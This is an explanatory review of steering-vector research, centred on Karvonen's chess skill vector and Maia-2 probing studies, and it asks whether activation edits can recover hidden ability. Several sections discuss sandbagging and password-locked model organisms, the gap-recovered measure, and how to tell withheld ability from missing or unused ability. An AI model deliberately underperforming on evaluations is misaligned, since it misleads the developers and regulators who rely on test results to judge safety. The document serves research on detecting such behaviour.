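# Skill vectors in chess transformers and capability steering in language models

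## Background on steering vectors, chess ratings and sandbagging

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a neural network's internal activity while it runs, to change its behaviour without retraining it. Most work on steering vectors targets traits of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), such as flattery or the refusal of harmful requests, but a smaller line of work targets ability. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on records of human chess games and raised its win rate with a "skill vector", a direction that runs from low-rated to high-rated play. If a similar edit worked on large language models, it could help researchers get better answers from a model and find out what it can do when its test scores understate its ability.

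### Next-token prediction and the residual stream

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how they work. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each a number. A lookup table turns each number into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand values, and the network adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from other tokens, a step called attention, and applies further calculations to the result. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and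 the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Each layer computes a change to the vector it receives and adds that change to the vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Karvonen's chess networks, it has 512 dimensions and passes through 8 or 16 layers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta language model that Braun studies, it has 4,096 dimensions and passes through 32 layers. The values in the residual stream are activations, which vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

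Training of this kind rewards a model for predicting the likely continuation, which may not be the best one. Karvonen's network was trained on games written as strings of characters, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned only to predict the next character. In a game between weak players, the accurate prediction is often a weak move.

### Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. It multiplies the activation vector by a table of learned weights, with one column for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. Karvonen trained one probe for each square of the chessboard, with 13 classes (empty, or one of six pieces in either colour). On games unseen by the network, the best probes classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. The same procedure on a network with random weights reached 74.7 per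 cent, so the 99.6 per cent figure overstates how much the trained network had learned, and a probe's accuracy means little without such a baseline.

A successful probe shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not whether the network uses it to produce its output. To test this, researchers change the activations along the corresponding direction and check whether the output changes. They need a vector to do this, and they usually get it in one of two ways.

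One way takes the vector from the probe. A probe that separates two classes, say strong and weak players, has a column of weights for each, and subtracting one column from the other gives a direction:

v = w(strong) − w(weak)

The other way needs no classifier. Researchers run the model on two sets of examples, average the activations at a chosen layer over each set, and subtract:

v = μ(positive) − μ(negative)

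Braun's thesis computes a difference-in-means vector for a language model's preference for immediate rewards. The model receives a question offering 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week, once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Braun records the residual stream at the answer letter after layer 13 in both runs, and the vector is the average difference between them over 250 such questions. The two versions of a question differ only in the letter, so most of what they share cancels out.

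The two methods can give different directions. Training fits a probe's weights to whatever separates the classes most cleanly. The difference in means captures everything that differs on average between the two sets, including unintended differences. If the examples of strong play also come from longer games, for instance, some of the vector will encode game length.

### The additive edit, its scale and its layer

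With a vector in hand, the intervention is one line of arithmetic:

x' = x + αv

Here x is the residual stream at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α sets the scale. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α away from it. The rest of the network then runs as usual on x'.

A very small α has no measurable effect, and a very large one ruins the output. Karvonen reports that pushing the chess model too hard produced illegal moves and random characters. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove for a simplified model that, as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls, and that tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it. In a middle range of α, the target tokens have therefore become more likely, but the distribution has not yet concentrated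 on a few words. The peak also moves with the context, so one fixed α will be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Braun suggests that large values do damage because they may push the activations into regions that did not occur in the later layers' training.

α means little without the length of v and the usual size of the residual stream at that layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore also reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream. Raj's experiments also show that a moderate push can do damage that the experimenter's own checks miss. On four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Raj chose scales for seven traits, intended to keep the drop in accuracy on three standard benchmarks to at most 3 percentage points. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not among the three, fell by 10.2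 points on average. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and in 42 of the 56 conditions the change was too small to distinguish from noise, so the average is better evidence than any single condition.

The layer matters as much as the scale. One of Karvonen's edits removed a piece from the 8-layer network's internal record of the board, and counted as a success when the network then chose moves that would be legal without that piece. Applied at a single layer, the edit succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time at the first layer, 85.5 per cent at the fifth and 42.5 per cent at the last. Plausibly, an early edit comes before the network has computed the board position, and a late one comes after much of the move is settled. The layer also matters in language models, but the best one varies between models. Raj's procedure selected layers 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5. In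 *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested the common practice of steering at the middle layer on two small models. It had no effect on either, although steering at another layer worked on both. *TopoSteer* (2026) reports that steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at layer 15 raised performance, while steering at some other layers pushed it below the unsteered level.

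Experimenters therefore search over layers and scales. If they try a hundred settings and report only the best, they will find an apparent improvement even if the vector does nothing. A sound experiment uses one set of questions to choose the setting and another to measure its effect.

### Elo ratings

Chess has a measure of ability that language tasks lack. The Elo rating gives each player a number, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, meaning the average number of points per game when a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. Going the other way, an observed score p against an opponent converts to a rating difference D:

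D = −400 · log10(1/p − 1)

An even score, p = 0.5, gives a rating difference of D = 0. Karvonen's 16-layer network scored 64 per cent against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess engine. Since 1/0.64 − 1 = 0.5625, and the base-10 logarithm of 0.5625 is about −0.25, D is about +100. Karvonen rates that level at roughly 1300, which would place the network near 1400 in those games. This estimate depends on the engine's rating, which is itself approximate.

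The conversion from win rate to rating is nonlinear. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent corresponds to about 35 rating points, while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent corresponds to about 130. Two interventions that raise a win rate by the same number of percentage points can therefore produce quite different gains in strength.

### Sandbagging and the gap recovered

A model may score low on a test because it lacks the ability being tested. It may also have the ability but not use it in that setting, as when a chess network predicts weak moves for weak players, or it may be holding back on purpose. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can do little when the ability is missing. A gain from steering is therefore some evidence that the model already had the ability.

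Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on an evaluation while retaining the ability to do better. It matters for governance because developers and regulators rely on evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers intentionally give an unwanted behaviour so that they can study that behaviour under controlled conditions.

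A password-locked model is a model organism that answers well only when a password is in the prompt. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, made theirs by further training on 240 multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once with the password and the correct letter as the target, and once without the password and with a wrong letter as the target. This design is useful because the experimenter can use the password to find out the model's full ability, a reference point that nobody has for a model that sandbags of its own accord.

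Knowing both ends makes it possible to score an intervention by the share of the lost accuracy that it restores, the gap recovered:

R = (accuracy after the edit − suppressed accuracy) / (full accuracy − suppressed accuracy)

Suppose a locked model scores 20 per cent without the password and 80 per cent with it, and an edit to its activations raises the locked score to 65 per cent. Then R = (65 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.75. R is 0 if the edit leaves the locked score unchanged and 1 if it raises the score to 80 per cent. Tan and colleagues use this measure for reference grafting, an edit that sets the activation's coordinate along a direction to its value in honest answers. Ordinary steering instead adds a fixed amount along the direction.

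The ratio is unstable when the gap is small. With a gap of 2 points, a chance fluctuation of one point moves R by 0.5. Tan and colleagues accepted a trained model organism only if its gap was at least 20 points. On multiple-choice tests, R can also rise without any recovery of ability. A model that gives wrong answers on purpose can score well below the 25 per cent expected from blind guessing among four options. If its suppressed accuracy is 5 per cent and its full accuracy is 85 per cent, an edit that merely scrambled its answers would raise its accuracy to 25 per cent, giving R = 0.25.

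### Random-direction controls

The scrambling example is one reason steering experiments need a control. Any large enough intervention disturbs a network, and the disturbance may by itself raise or lower a score. In a random-direction control, the experimenter repeats the intervention with a random vector of the same length at the same layer. Only the part of the effect that the random vector does not reproduce counts as evidence for the chosen direction.

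In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, Kirtane and Huang (2026) gave a Llama model mathematics questions in twelve languages, with worked examples in English, and added a vector meant to shift the examples towards the language of the question. Average accuracy rose from 61.0 to 65.9 per cent. Random vectors of equal length raised it to 62.4 per cent, so more than a quarter of the apparent gain needed no information about language. Raj found a clearer difference: the trait vectors shifted the probability of the target answer by 0.124 on average, while random vectors of equal length left it almost unchanged. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), however, a random direction at high strength lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points. That experiment used only one random direction, whereas Raj drew twenty for each setting, which gives a much better idea of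 how much random vectors can change the results.

Outperforming a random vector is a fairly weak test of a steering vector, because in a space of thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to nearly any direction the network uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for a target task with other vectors of equal length. In a Qwen model, the target vector had a normalised effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random vector, but three other structured directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67. In a Llama model, none of the comparison directions came close to the target vector's effect. A random control can rule out an effect due only to the vector's length, but showing that the chosen direction is special requires comparing it with other meaningful directions.

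Adding a skill vector raised a chess transformer's performance. Can telling a large language model that it is an expert, or adding a vector to its activations, reliably do the same? And when training or instructions have made a model underperform, can editing its activations bring out the ability it isn't using?

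## How a skill vector was found in a chess transformer and what it changed

Karvonen's experiment grew out of earlier work on the board game Othello. Researchers had trained small transformers on Othello games and tried to recover the board position from their activations. This worked for a network trained on games of random legal moves, but gave poor results for one trained on 132,921 games between people. Karvonen suspected that this was too little data and turned to chess, because the internet holds billions of recorded games. Unlike random games, human games also involve players of different strengths, and knowing how strong the players are helps to predict their next move.

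### Two networks trained on Lichess games

Karvonen trained two networks on 16 million games from the public database of Lichess, a free chess website. One had 8 layers and 25 million weights, and the other had 16 layers and 50 million. In an earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), he says he first considered adapting an existing Llama model but quickly gave up because of the hardware costs. Training from scratch was cheaper, taking 72 hours on one consumer graphics card for the smaller network and 38 hours on four for the larger.

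Each network's input holds up to 1,023 characters from a set of 32, and the network predicts one character at a time, so writing the move "Nf3" takes three predictions. The networks received no rules, no picture of the board and no ratings, so any information about the players' strength had to come from the moves. After training, the 16-layer network made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and the 8-layer network 99.6 per cent. Memorised games cannot explain this accuracy, because all 100 games in a sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

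### The probe for player strength

Karvonen used the player ratings in the Lichess records to test whether the activations encoded playing strength. His first probe estimated White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35, since a few opening moves reveal little about a player. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on a network with random weights had an average error of only 215 points, because most games in the data involve players rated between 1550 and 1900.

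He then left out the players in the middle and trained a probe to separate those rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. On games held back from training, it classified 90.5 per cent of players correctly for the 16-layer network and 88.6 per cent for the 8-layer network. On networks with random weights, the figures were 69.3 and 70.2 per cent, so training the networks added about 20 percentage points. The random networks scored well above 50 per cent, presumably because they still pass on a scrambled copy of their input, and the text of a game contains some clues to the players' strength. These results apply only to players at the two ends of the range, and the probe would do worse on the typical Lichess game, which falls between them.

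The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer of each network, but the board probe peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer network and layer 12 in the 16-layer network. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the position and a range of possible moves while estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate influences the choice of move in the final layers. The evidence for this ordering is weak. Skill probes on the random networks also became more accurate with depth, which Karvonen calls peculiar and does not explain.

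### Building the vector and adding it

Karvonen built one skill vector from the probe's weights and another from the difference between the mean activations in 2,000 games by high-skill players and 2,000 by low-skill players. He took these activations at each layer, again between turns 25 and 35. The main results come from the mean-difference vectors.

Karvonen added the vector to a layer's final bias, a constant that the layer adds to the residual stream at every token. This has the same effect as editing the residual stream directly and requires no extra computation. So the edit acted from the first character of the game, although the vector came from the middle of games. He reports that the edit worked at all stages of the game.

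The best settings for raising skill were a scale of 0.1 at layers 11 to 15 of the 16-layer network and at layers 4 to 7 of the 8-layer network. The numbering appears to start from zero, so these would be the last five and last four layers. For lowering skill, the best settings were −0.1 at layers 1 to 15 of the larger network and −0.2 at layers 3 to 7 of the smaller one. The additions build up in the residual stream. If the vectors at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, five additions of 0.1 amount to about half the average difference between strong and weak games. Karvonen scaled the probe vectors to a length of 1, so the best scales for those vectors, such as 0.6 and 2.5, are not comparable with 0.1.

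He accepted a setting only if more than 98 per cent of the network's moves remained legal. This rules out severe damage but is fairly loose. The unedited 16-layer network makes about 2 illegal moves in 1,000, and the condition allows up to 20, which could mean nearly one illegal move in a 40-move game. An edit could pass the check and still somewhat damage the network's record of the board.

### Win rates against Stockfish

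Karvonen had each version of the network play 5,000 games against Stockfish 16 at level 0, the engine's weakest setting. Because the network can read only 1,023 characters, he stopped games after 90 turns and had Stockfish evaluate the position. He gave the win to a side ahead by more than 100 centipawns, the value of one pawn, and otherwise counted the game as a draw. Games began from the normal starting position in half of the conditions and after 20 random moves in the rest.

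The table gives Karvonen's win rates as percentages. The rating columns come from converting each win rate to an Elo difference from Stockfish and comparing it with the unedited network's difference in the same row.

| Network and board | Unedited | Vector added | Rating change | Vector subtracted | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, standard | 69.6 | 72.3 | +23 | 11.9 | −492 |
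| 8 layers, standard | 49.6 | 54.8 | +36 | 5.5 | −491 |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | +232 | 5.9 | −202 |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | +155 | 3.6 | −279 |

For the 16-layer network on the standard board, the conversion runs as follows:

D(unedited) = −400 · log10(1/0.696 − 1) ≈ +144

D(added) = −400 · log10(1/0.723 − 1) ≈ +167

D(subtracted) = −400 · log10(1/0.119 − 1) ≈ −348

Adding the vector therefore led to a gain of about 23 points, and subtracting it led to a loss of about 492. On random boards, the same network went from −279.2 to −47.5, a gain of about 232 points.

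The unedited 16-layer network scores 69.6 per cent here but 64 per cent in Karvonen's general evaluation. In that evaluation, Stockfish had a fixed time for each move. In the skill experiments, Karvonen instead limited it to searching 100,000 positions per move, which made the games faster and less dependent on the processor. Comparisons within the table are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the 64 per cent figure.

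With 5,000 games, the 95 per cent margin of error on a win rate is at most about 1.4 percentage points. The changes on random boards are much larger than that. The gain of 2.7 points on the standard board is about three times the standard error of the difference. A gain that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if Karvonen had tried only one setting, but he tried many, which makes a chance result more likely.

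### How much of the lost strength the vector restored

The random opening cut the 16-layer network's win rate from 69.6 to 16.7 per cent, and the vector brought it back to 43.2. As a share of the drop, this is

(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) = 26.5 / 52.9 ≈ 0.50

For the 8-layer network, the share is 15.6 / 33.9, or about 0.46. Measured in rating points, the shares are 0.55 and 0.54. Karvonen writes in his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that the edit restores "about half" of the performance.

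This figure is much rougher than the gap recovered from a password-locked model, whose full accuracy on the same questions is known. Playing from a random position is a different task from playing from the normal one, because the pieces stand in places that rarely occur in human games and the random moves may already have decided the game. Nobody knows what win rate the network could reach from such positions if it used all of its ability. The vector would have recovered 80 per cent of the gap if that maximum were 50 per cent, but only 42 per cent if it were 80 per cent.

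### Why random openings made the networks play badly

Karvonen suggests that the fall to 16.7 per cent occurred because a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like one between very weak players, so the network predicts weak moves even if it could find better ones. Another possible explanation is that the networks had learned only the surface patterns of normal games and could not play well outside them.

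To check this, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4 per cent of them as low skill. The result fits the explanation but is weak evidence by itself. The probe has only two possible outputs, and he trained it on ordinary human games. It must assign one of the two labels even to a game unlike any of those, so the label does not necessarily mean that the network has estimated anything about the players.

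The win rates provide a better test. If both networks were predicting the moves of equally weak players, they should perform about equally badly, because the larger network's extra ability would go unused. On random boards, they nearly did. The 16-layer network was about 13 rating points stronger than the 8-layer network, compared with about 147 points on standard boards. Adding the skill vector widened the random-board difference to about 89 points. Karvonen also suggests that the larger network gained more because it had more unused ability.

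The results of subtracting the vector also suggest that the random opening pushes the networks towards weak play. If it does, subtracting the vector should weaken them less after a random opening than on a standard board. The 16-layer network lost 202 points instead of 492, and the 8-layer network lost 279 instead of 491.

Luck in the random positions cannot explain the pattern. If the random moves decided many games regardless of later play, they would favour each side about equally often and pull win rates towards 50 per cent. A network that normally scores 70 per cent would then drop to between 50 and 70, but this one dropped to 17. Luck is also the same with and without the vector, so it cannot explain the gain from adding the vector.

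Alternatively, the skill vector may improve play without changing any estimate of the players' strength. Games by strong players differ from games by weak players in many ways, including how orderly the positions are, so adding the vector may move the activations back towards those of ordinary games, where the rest of the network works better. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from Karvonen's. One test would be to build a second vector by subtracting average activations in random-opening games from those in ordinary games between players of middling strength. If that vector restored as much playing strength as the skill vector, the network's poor play would be due to the unusual positions. Running the board probe on random-opening games would also help, since a network that does not represent where the pieces are cannot play well at any level of skill.

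### The small gain from the normal starting position

The vector had little effect on standard boards. Karvonen suggests this is because the networks were already playing as well as they could. The average rating in the training data is 1,690, which is higher than the networks' own level, so an ordinary opening already points to players stronger than the networks. A vector that points to even stronger players would then not improve the networks' play.

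The numbers are broadly consistent with this. If level 0 is rated 1300, the unedited 16-layer network played at about 1440 in these games and the 8-layer network at about 1300. Both are below 1690, and neither gained much. The comparison is loose because ratings are only comparable within one pool of players. The 1690 figure comes from people playing on Lichess, and the 1300 figure comes from chess engines playing each other, so the 250-point gap between 1440 and 1690 could actually be considerably larger or smaller.

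The suggestion also predicts that a network trained on the games of much weaker players, but large enough to play better than they do, would gain a lot from a skill vector on the standard board. Karvonen did not test this. The random boards come close to such a test, since the players there appear weaker than the network is able to play, and the vector helps. But random boards also change the position, which training on weaker players' games would not do.

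Later work on chess models gives some support to the idea of a graded scale of skill. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (2025) describes a model that represents each human player by a style vector. The researchers took 100 pairs of a weaker and a stronger player and mixed their vectors in varying proportions:

u = (1 − λ) · u(weak) + λ · u(strong), with λ between 0 and 1

The resulting artificial players had skill levels between those of the two real ones. Mixing is gentler than Karvonen's edit because every mixture lies between two players the model already represents, while an added skill vector can push the activations beyond anything that occurred in training. The mixing experiment also includes skill measurements at many points between the two players, whereas Karvonen says his edit worked across a range of settings but gives win rates only for the best ones.

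### The search for settings and the choice of opponent

Karvonen's search over settings may have inflated his results. If he had tested 20 settings that had no effect, each over 5,000 games from the normal starting position, the best result would on average have exceeded the true win rate by about 1.2 percentage points by chance. That is a large part of the 2.7-point gain he reports for the 16-layer network, and his paper doesn't mention testing the chosen settings on new games. The true gain from the normal starting position may therefore be smaller than reported. The 26.5-point gain on random boards is too large for luck to explain.

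In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that learns by playing against itself. They used its network without the usual search through future moves. On some chess puzzles, the network's middle layers favoured the correct move, often a sacrifice, but its last layers replaced it with a safer one. The researchers built steering vectors that reduced the network's preference for safe moves and scaled them to the average size of the activations at each layer. They chose the strength of the edit on a random half of 10,000 puzzles, measured its effect on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

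The best edit reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 and raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. With the edit's strength fixed at the best value for the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. On a separate set of puzzles whose solution had appeared in a middle layer and then disappeared, the same edit recovered 71.7 per cent. The method is more careful than Karvonen's, but the measure is narrower. Puzzles are designed to reward bold moves, so a less cautious network may solve more of them without playing better chess. Karvonen avoided this problem by measuring the results of whole games.

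Karvonen tested the unedited networks against several levels of Stockfish but the skill vector only against level 0. That level's official rating is 1,320 at 120 seconds per move, whereas he allowed 0.1 seconds in his general evaluation. When he played level 0 against itself, the fast version scored 45 per cent against a version with 100 times as much time per move, so his figure of 1,300 is good enough for a rough rating. The larger concern is that a gain against one weak opponent may only reflect a better way of punishing that opponent's typical mistakes. Games against a range of opponents, or a strong engine's evaluation of each move, would show whether the edited network had become stronger in general.

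### Mean-difference vectors and probe vectors

In Karvonen's tests, mean-difference vectors were clearly better than probe vectors at raising skill only in the 8-layer network, and they were worse at lowering skill in both networks. For raising skill on random boards, the mean-difference vector gave a win rate of 31.3 per cent against 24.7 for the probe vector in the 8-layer network. In the 16-layer network the rates were 43.2 and 42.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. For lowering skill on standard boards, where a lower win rate is better, the probe vector gave 3.8 per cent against 5.5 in the 8-layer network and 7.9 against 11.9 in the 16-layer network. These results do not fully support Karvonen's statement in the paper that mean-difference vectors were more successful in all of the skill tests. The blog post's claim that the mean-difference method works "slightly better"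 is closer to the evidence, but it holds only for raising skill.

Two vectors built in different ways from the same contrast between strong and weak games improved the larger network by nearly the same amount, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of either method. Any flaw in that contrast would still affect both vectors.

### Random vectors and better placebos

Karvonen did not compare the skill vector with a random vector of the same length. This matters most for the subtraction results, because almost any disturbance can make a chess player worse. With the vector subtracted, the 16-layer network played at a rating of roughly 950. The low-skill examples came from players rated below 1550, and most players in the database were rated above that, so many of the low-skill players were probably much stronger than 950. The subtraction may have shifted the network's play to a skill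 level below that of the weak players it learned from, or it may simply have damaged its play. A random-vector comparison would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The missing control is less serious for the gain on random boards, because random changes to a chess transformer's activations usually have little effect. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on 94 million Lichess games and used probe vectors to delete from its internal board the piece it was about to move. The network's top choice stayed the same only 0.05 per cent of the time after this edit, compared with 98.75 per cent after adding a random vector of equal length. In Leela, the safety vectors clearly outperformed the average of 50 random vectors. In *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the chess network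 Maia-2, amplifying randomly chosen features raised the share of best moves at the lowest skill level by less than 2 points. It would therefore be surprising if a random vector had lifted Karvonen's network from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent.

Davis and colleagues also tried adding the network's own activations from six tokens later in the same game, at the same scale, as a control. Although this "patch" is a valid internal state, it did much more damage than random noise. The probability that the network gave to legal moves fell from 99.7 to 55.0 per cent, and was still only 62.0 per cent when the researchers judged the moves against the later position.

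*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) is the clearest example of how steering, which normally gives good evidence that a network uses a direction, can mislead. The paper studies a chess transformer with 270 million weights that plays without searching ahead. It tests for absolute pins, in which a piece cannot legally move because doing so would expose its own king to attack. A linear probe detected pins well above several baselines, and pushing the activations along the pin direction changed the network's estimate of who was winning. But a push of the same size along a placebo direction, for the broader fact that a king stands in line with a rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect, even though the two directions were nearly perpendicular. Pushing along the pin direction also rarely changed the move the network recommended, though it often changed the evaluation.

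Karvonen's result avoids the problem about recommended moves, because he counted games won and the vector could raise that count only by changing moves. The placebo problem still applies, since vectors built from other contrasts between games, such as tidy against chaotic positions or familiar against unfamiliar openings, might work as well as the skill vector or better. Better-designed probes have already led to a similar correction for another chess transformer, Maia-3. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* retracts an earlier claim that one component detects knight forks (a knight attacking two pieces at once) and suggests that it mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

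### Edit scale and the part that stayed lost

The vector restored only half of the lost performance. Karvonen suggests that the networks may play unfamiliar positions badly whatever strength they are imitating, or that they may have more ability that a better edit would bring out. He considers his method very crude and does not choose between the two explanations.

Experiments with board edits show how much using a fixed scale can reduce an edit's success rate. Karvonen's piece-removal edit succeeded 92 per cent of the time on the 16-layer network when he applied it at several layers. The rate rose to about 98 per cent when he tried a range of scales for each move and counted the edit as successful if any of them worked. This is an upper bound, since he picked the scale after seeing which ones worked. He also tried calculating the scale that would lower the probe's score for the deleted piece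 to a chosen target, but this did 1 to 2 per cent worse than a single fixed scale. More complex edits, including one that adjusted the activations by gradient descent, also did no better than simple addition.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, measured how the best scale changes during a game. They deleted pieces from a 12-layer chess network's internal board in 500 games, with scales from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and expressed each scale relative to the size of the activations. Apart from the first move, where large scales did little harm, the edit worked only within a narrow range. The centre of that range at move x was close to

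H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7 · e^(−x)

This gives 0.56 at x = 1, 0.39 at x = 2 and about 0.30 from x = 5 onwards. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that each new token changes the residual stream less than the one before, so a smaller push is enough later in the game. They also suggest that the range narrows because the activations carry finer detail as the game goes on, and a large push can overwrite that detail.

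If skill edits follow the same curve, Karvonen's constant scale would have been too weak for the first few moves and about right afterwards. This would matter little on random boards, where the network starts playing only after 20 moves, so keeping the scale constant throughout the game would be unlikely to explain much of the missing half. The scale could still be wrong for individual positions, as it was in the board edits. Choosing the scale position by position and counting the games won would settle this for skill, but nobody has published that test.

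## Whether a weaker player lacks knowledge or leaves it unused

Karvonen's skill vector raised the network's win rate after random openings, which suggests that the network could play better than it did. A bad move alone does not show whether a network could have played better. If a bishop attacks the network's queen and the network pushes a pawn instead of saving the queen, it may be unable to find the saving move, it may be imitating a player who would miss it, or it may be losing on purpose.

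### Missing, unused and withheld ability

The network lacks the ability to save its queen from an attack if no prompt or modest edit to its activations leads it to the saving move. It may never have learned to detect that kind of attack, or it may detect the attack but fail to compute which squares are safe. In either case, it loses the queen whichever player it imitates, and only more training or more computation per move would help.

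The network has unused ability if it can find the stronger move but predicts the one a weak player would make. Such a prediction is not deceptive. The network would choose differently if it were given a higher rating as input, with the same board and weights.

A network withholds ability, as in sandbagging, if it can find the right move but avoids it because a low score serves some purpose. Human players do this when they lose games deliberately to enter a lower-rated section of a tournament. A network might save its queen in casual games but lose it in games that look like an evaluation, even when the position and the player it imitates are the same.

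Having the model play the same position at a higher rating can show that it has the ability. Failure at every rating is weaker evidence that the ability is missing, since a different prompt or edit might still work. Improvement does not show whether the ability was unused or withheld. To distinguish the two, experimenters could keep the board and rating fixed and change only the description of how the score will be used. If the model plays worse when a high score would have unwelcome consequences, withholding becomes more likely, but the network may only have learned that weak players appear in games with that description. Behaviour alone cannot rule this out, so researchers also look at the activations.

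A password-locked model is a useful stand-in for a model that withholds ability. But its makers trained it to answer badly, so it is not evidence that a model would do so without that training.

### How ratings enter Maia-2

Karvonen's network had to infer the players' strength from their moves, whereas Maia-2 receives it as an input. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a single network trained to predict a human player's move from the position and both players' ratings, a method known as skill conditioning. The earlier Maia used a separate network for each rating range, so its predictions could switch between a good move and a blunder from one range to the next. Maia's probability for the correct move rose steadily with rating in 1 per cent of randomly sampled positions, compared with 27 per cent for Maia-2.

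Maia-2 divides ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, first turns the board into eight feature maps, which become eight tokens. Two transformer blocks then combine the tokens through attention. Each token has a query and a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key sets how much information passes between them. Maia-2 computes a vector u from the two ratings and adds it to every query:

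(q_i + u) · k_j = q_i · k_j + u · k_j

The extra term, u · k_j, depends on the ratings and on token j, but not on the query token. Within a block, the ratings therefore give some features of the board more weight and others less. The tokens that enter the first block are the same at every rating. The output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each move, is also the same at every rating.

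### Positions where a higher rating corrects a blunder

*Playing Dumb*, the Maia-2 study by Difan Jiao and three colleagues at the University of Toronto, examines what changes inside the network when the rating changes. The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions in all 11 rating categories, always giving both players the same rating. They found 2.28 million positions where the network's preferred move was poor at low ratings, switched to the engine's best move at some higher rating and remained that move at all ratings above it.

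They then kept the positions where the lowest-rated choice was a blunder, meaning it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. This left 1,147,280 positions, which they split into training, validation and test sets.

The network can find the best move in all of these positions, since it does so at a high rating. There is also no reason to think it is withholding that ability at a low rating, because its training rewards it for reproducing weak players' mistakes. The study examines whether the network blunders at a low rating because it no longer registers the attack on the queen, or because it registers the attack but does not act on it.

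### Probes for 172 chess concepts

The researchers wrote 172 yes-or-no tests that a program can answer from the board alone. Of these, 128 check whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders, with one test per square for each side. The others cover dangers to the king and queen, forks, pins and features such as an open file. In 93.6 per cent of the selected positions, the high-rated move dealt with at least one tested concept that the low-rated move failed to deal with.

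For each concept, rating category and transformer block, the researchers trained a linear probe on equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Average accuracy on new positions was 96.0 per cent after the first block and 95.9 per cent after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across rating categories was only 0.57 percentage points.

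Probes trained at different ratings could each have learned a different internal code, so the researchers tested each probe at the other ratings without retraining it. Average accuracy was still about 95.5 per cent. Probes from the highest rating category scored about 93 per cent on activations from the lowest, so the rating alters the activations slightly, but most of the information stays in the same place.

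Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The convolutional network processes the board before the ratings have any effect, and each transformer block adds to its tokens instead of replacing them. Facts the convolutional network has already computed, such as whether a square is under attack, can therefore easily persist at every rating. The probes show that a low rating does not erase these facts, but they are weaker evidence about later calculations, which the ratings can affect.

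A low rating may also change part of what the network represents. Tang and colleagues found in their own probing experiment that the overall evaluation of a position varied with the rating, while concepts unrelated to skill did not. Choosing a good move requires evaluating the resulting position as well as seeing that a piece is in danger. Maia-2 could therefore represent the attack on the queen equally well at low and high ratings but evaluate the position differently.

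### Retraining the output layer

To test whether the low-rated activations contain enough information to choose the best move, the researchers retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which holds 8.2 per cent of the model's weights. They trained a separate output layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions where the best move dealt with that concept and the low-rated blunder did not. The target was always the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest rating category.

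The table gives the percentage of new positions in which the best move ranked first. It also includes two experiments that amplified features inside the network, described below.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unedited | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 57.3 | 85.4 |
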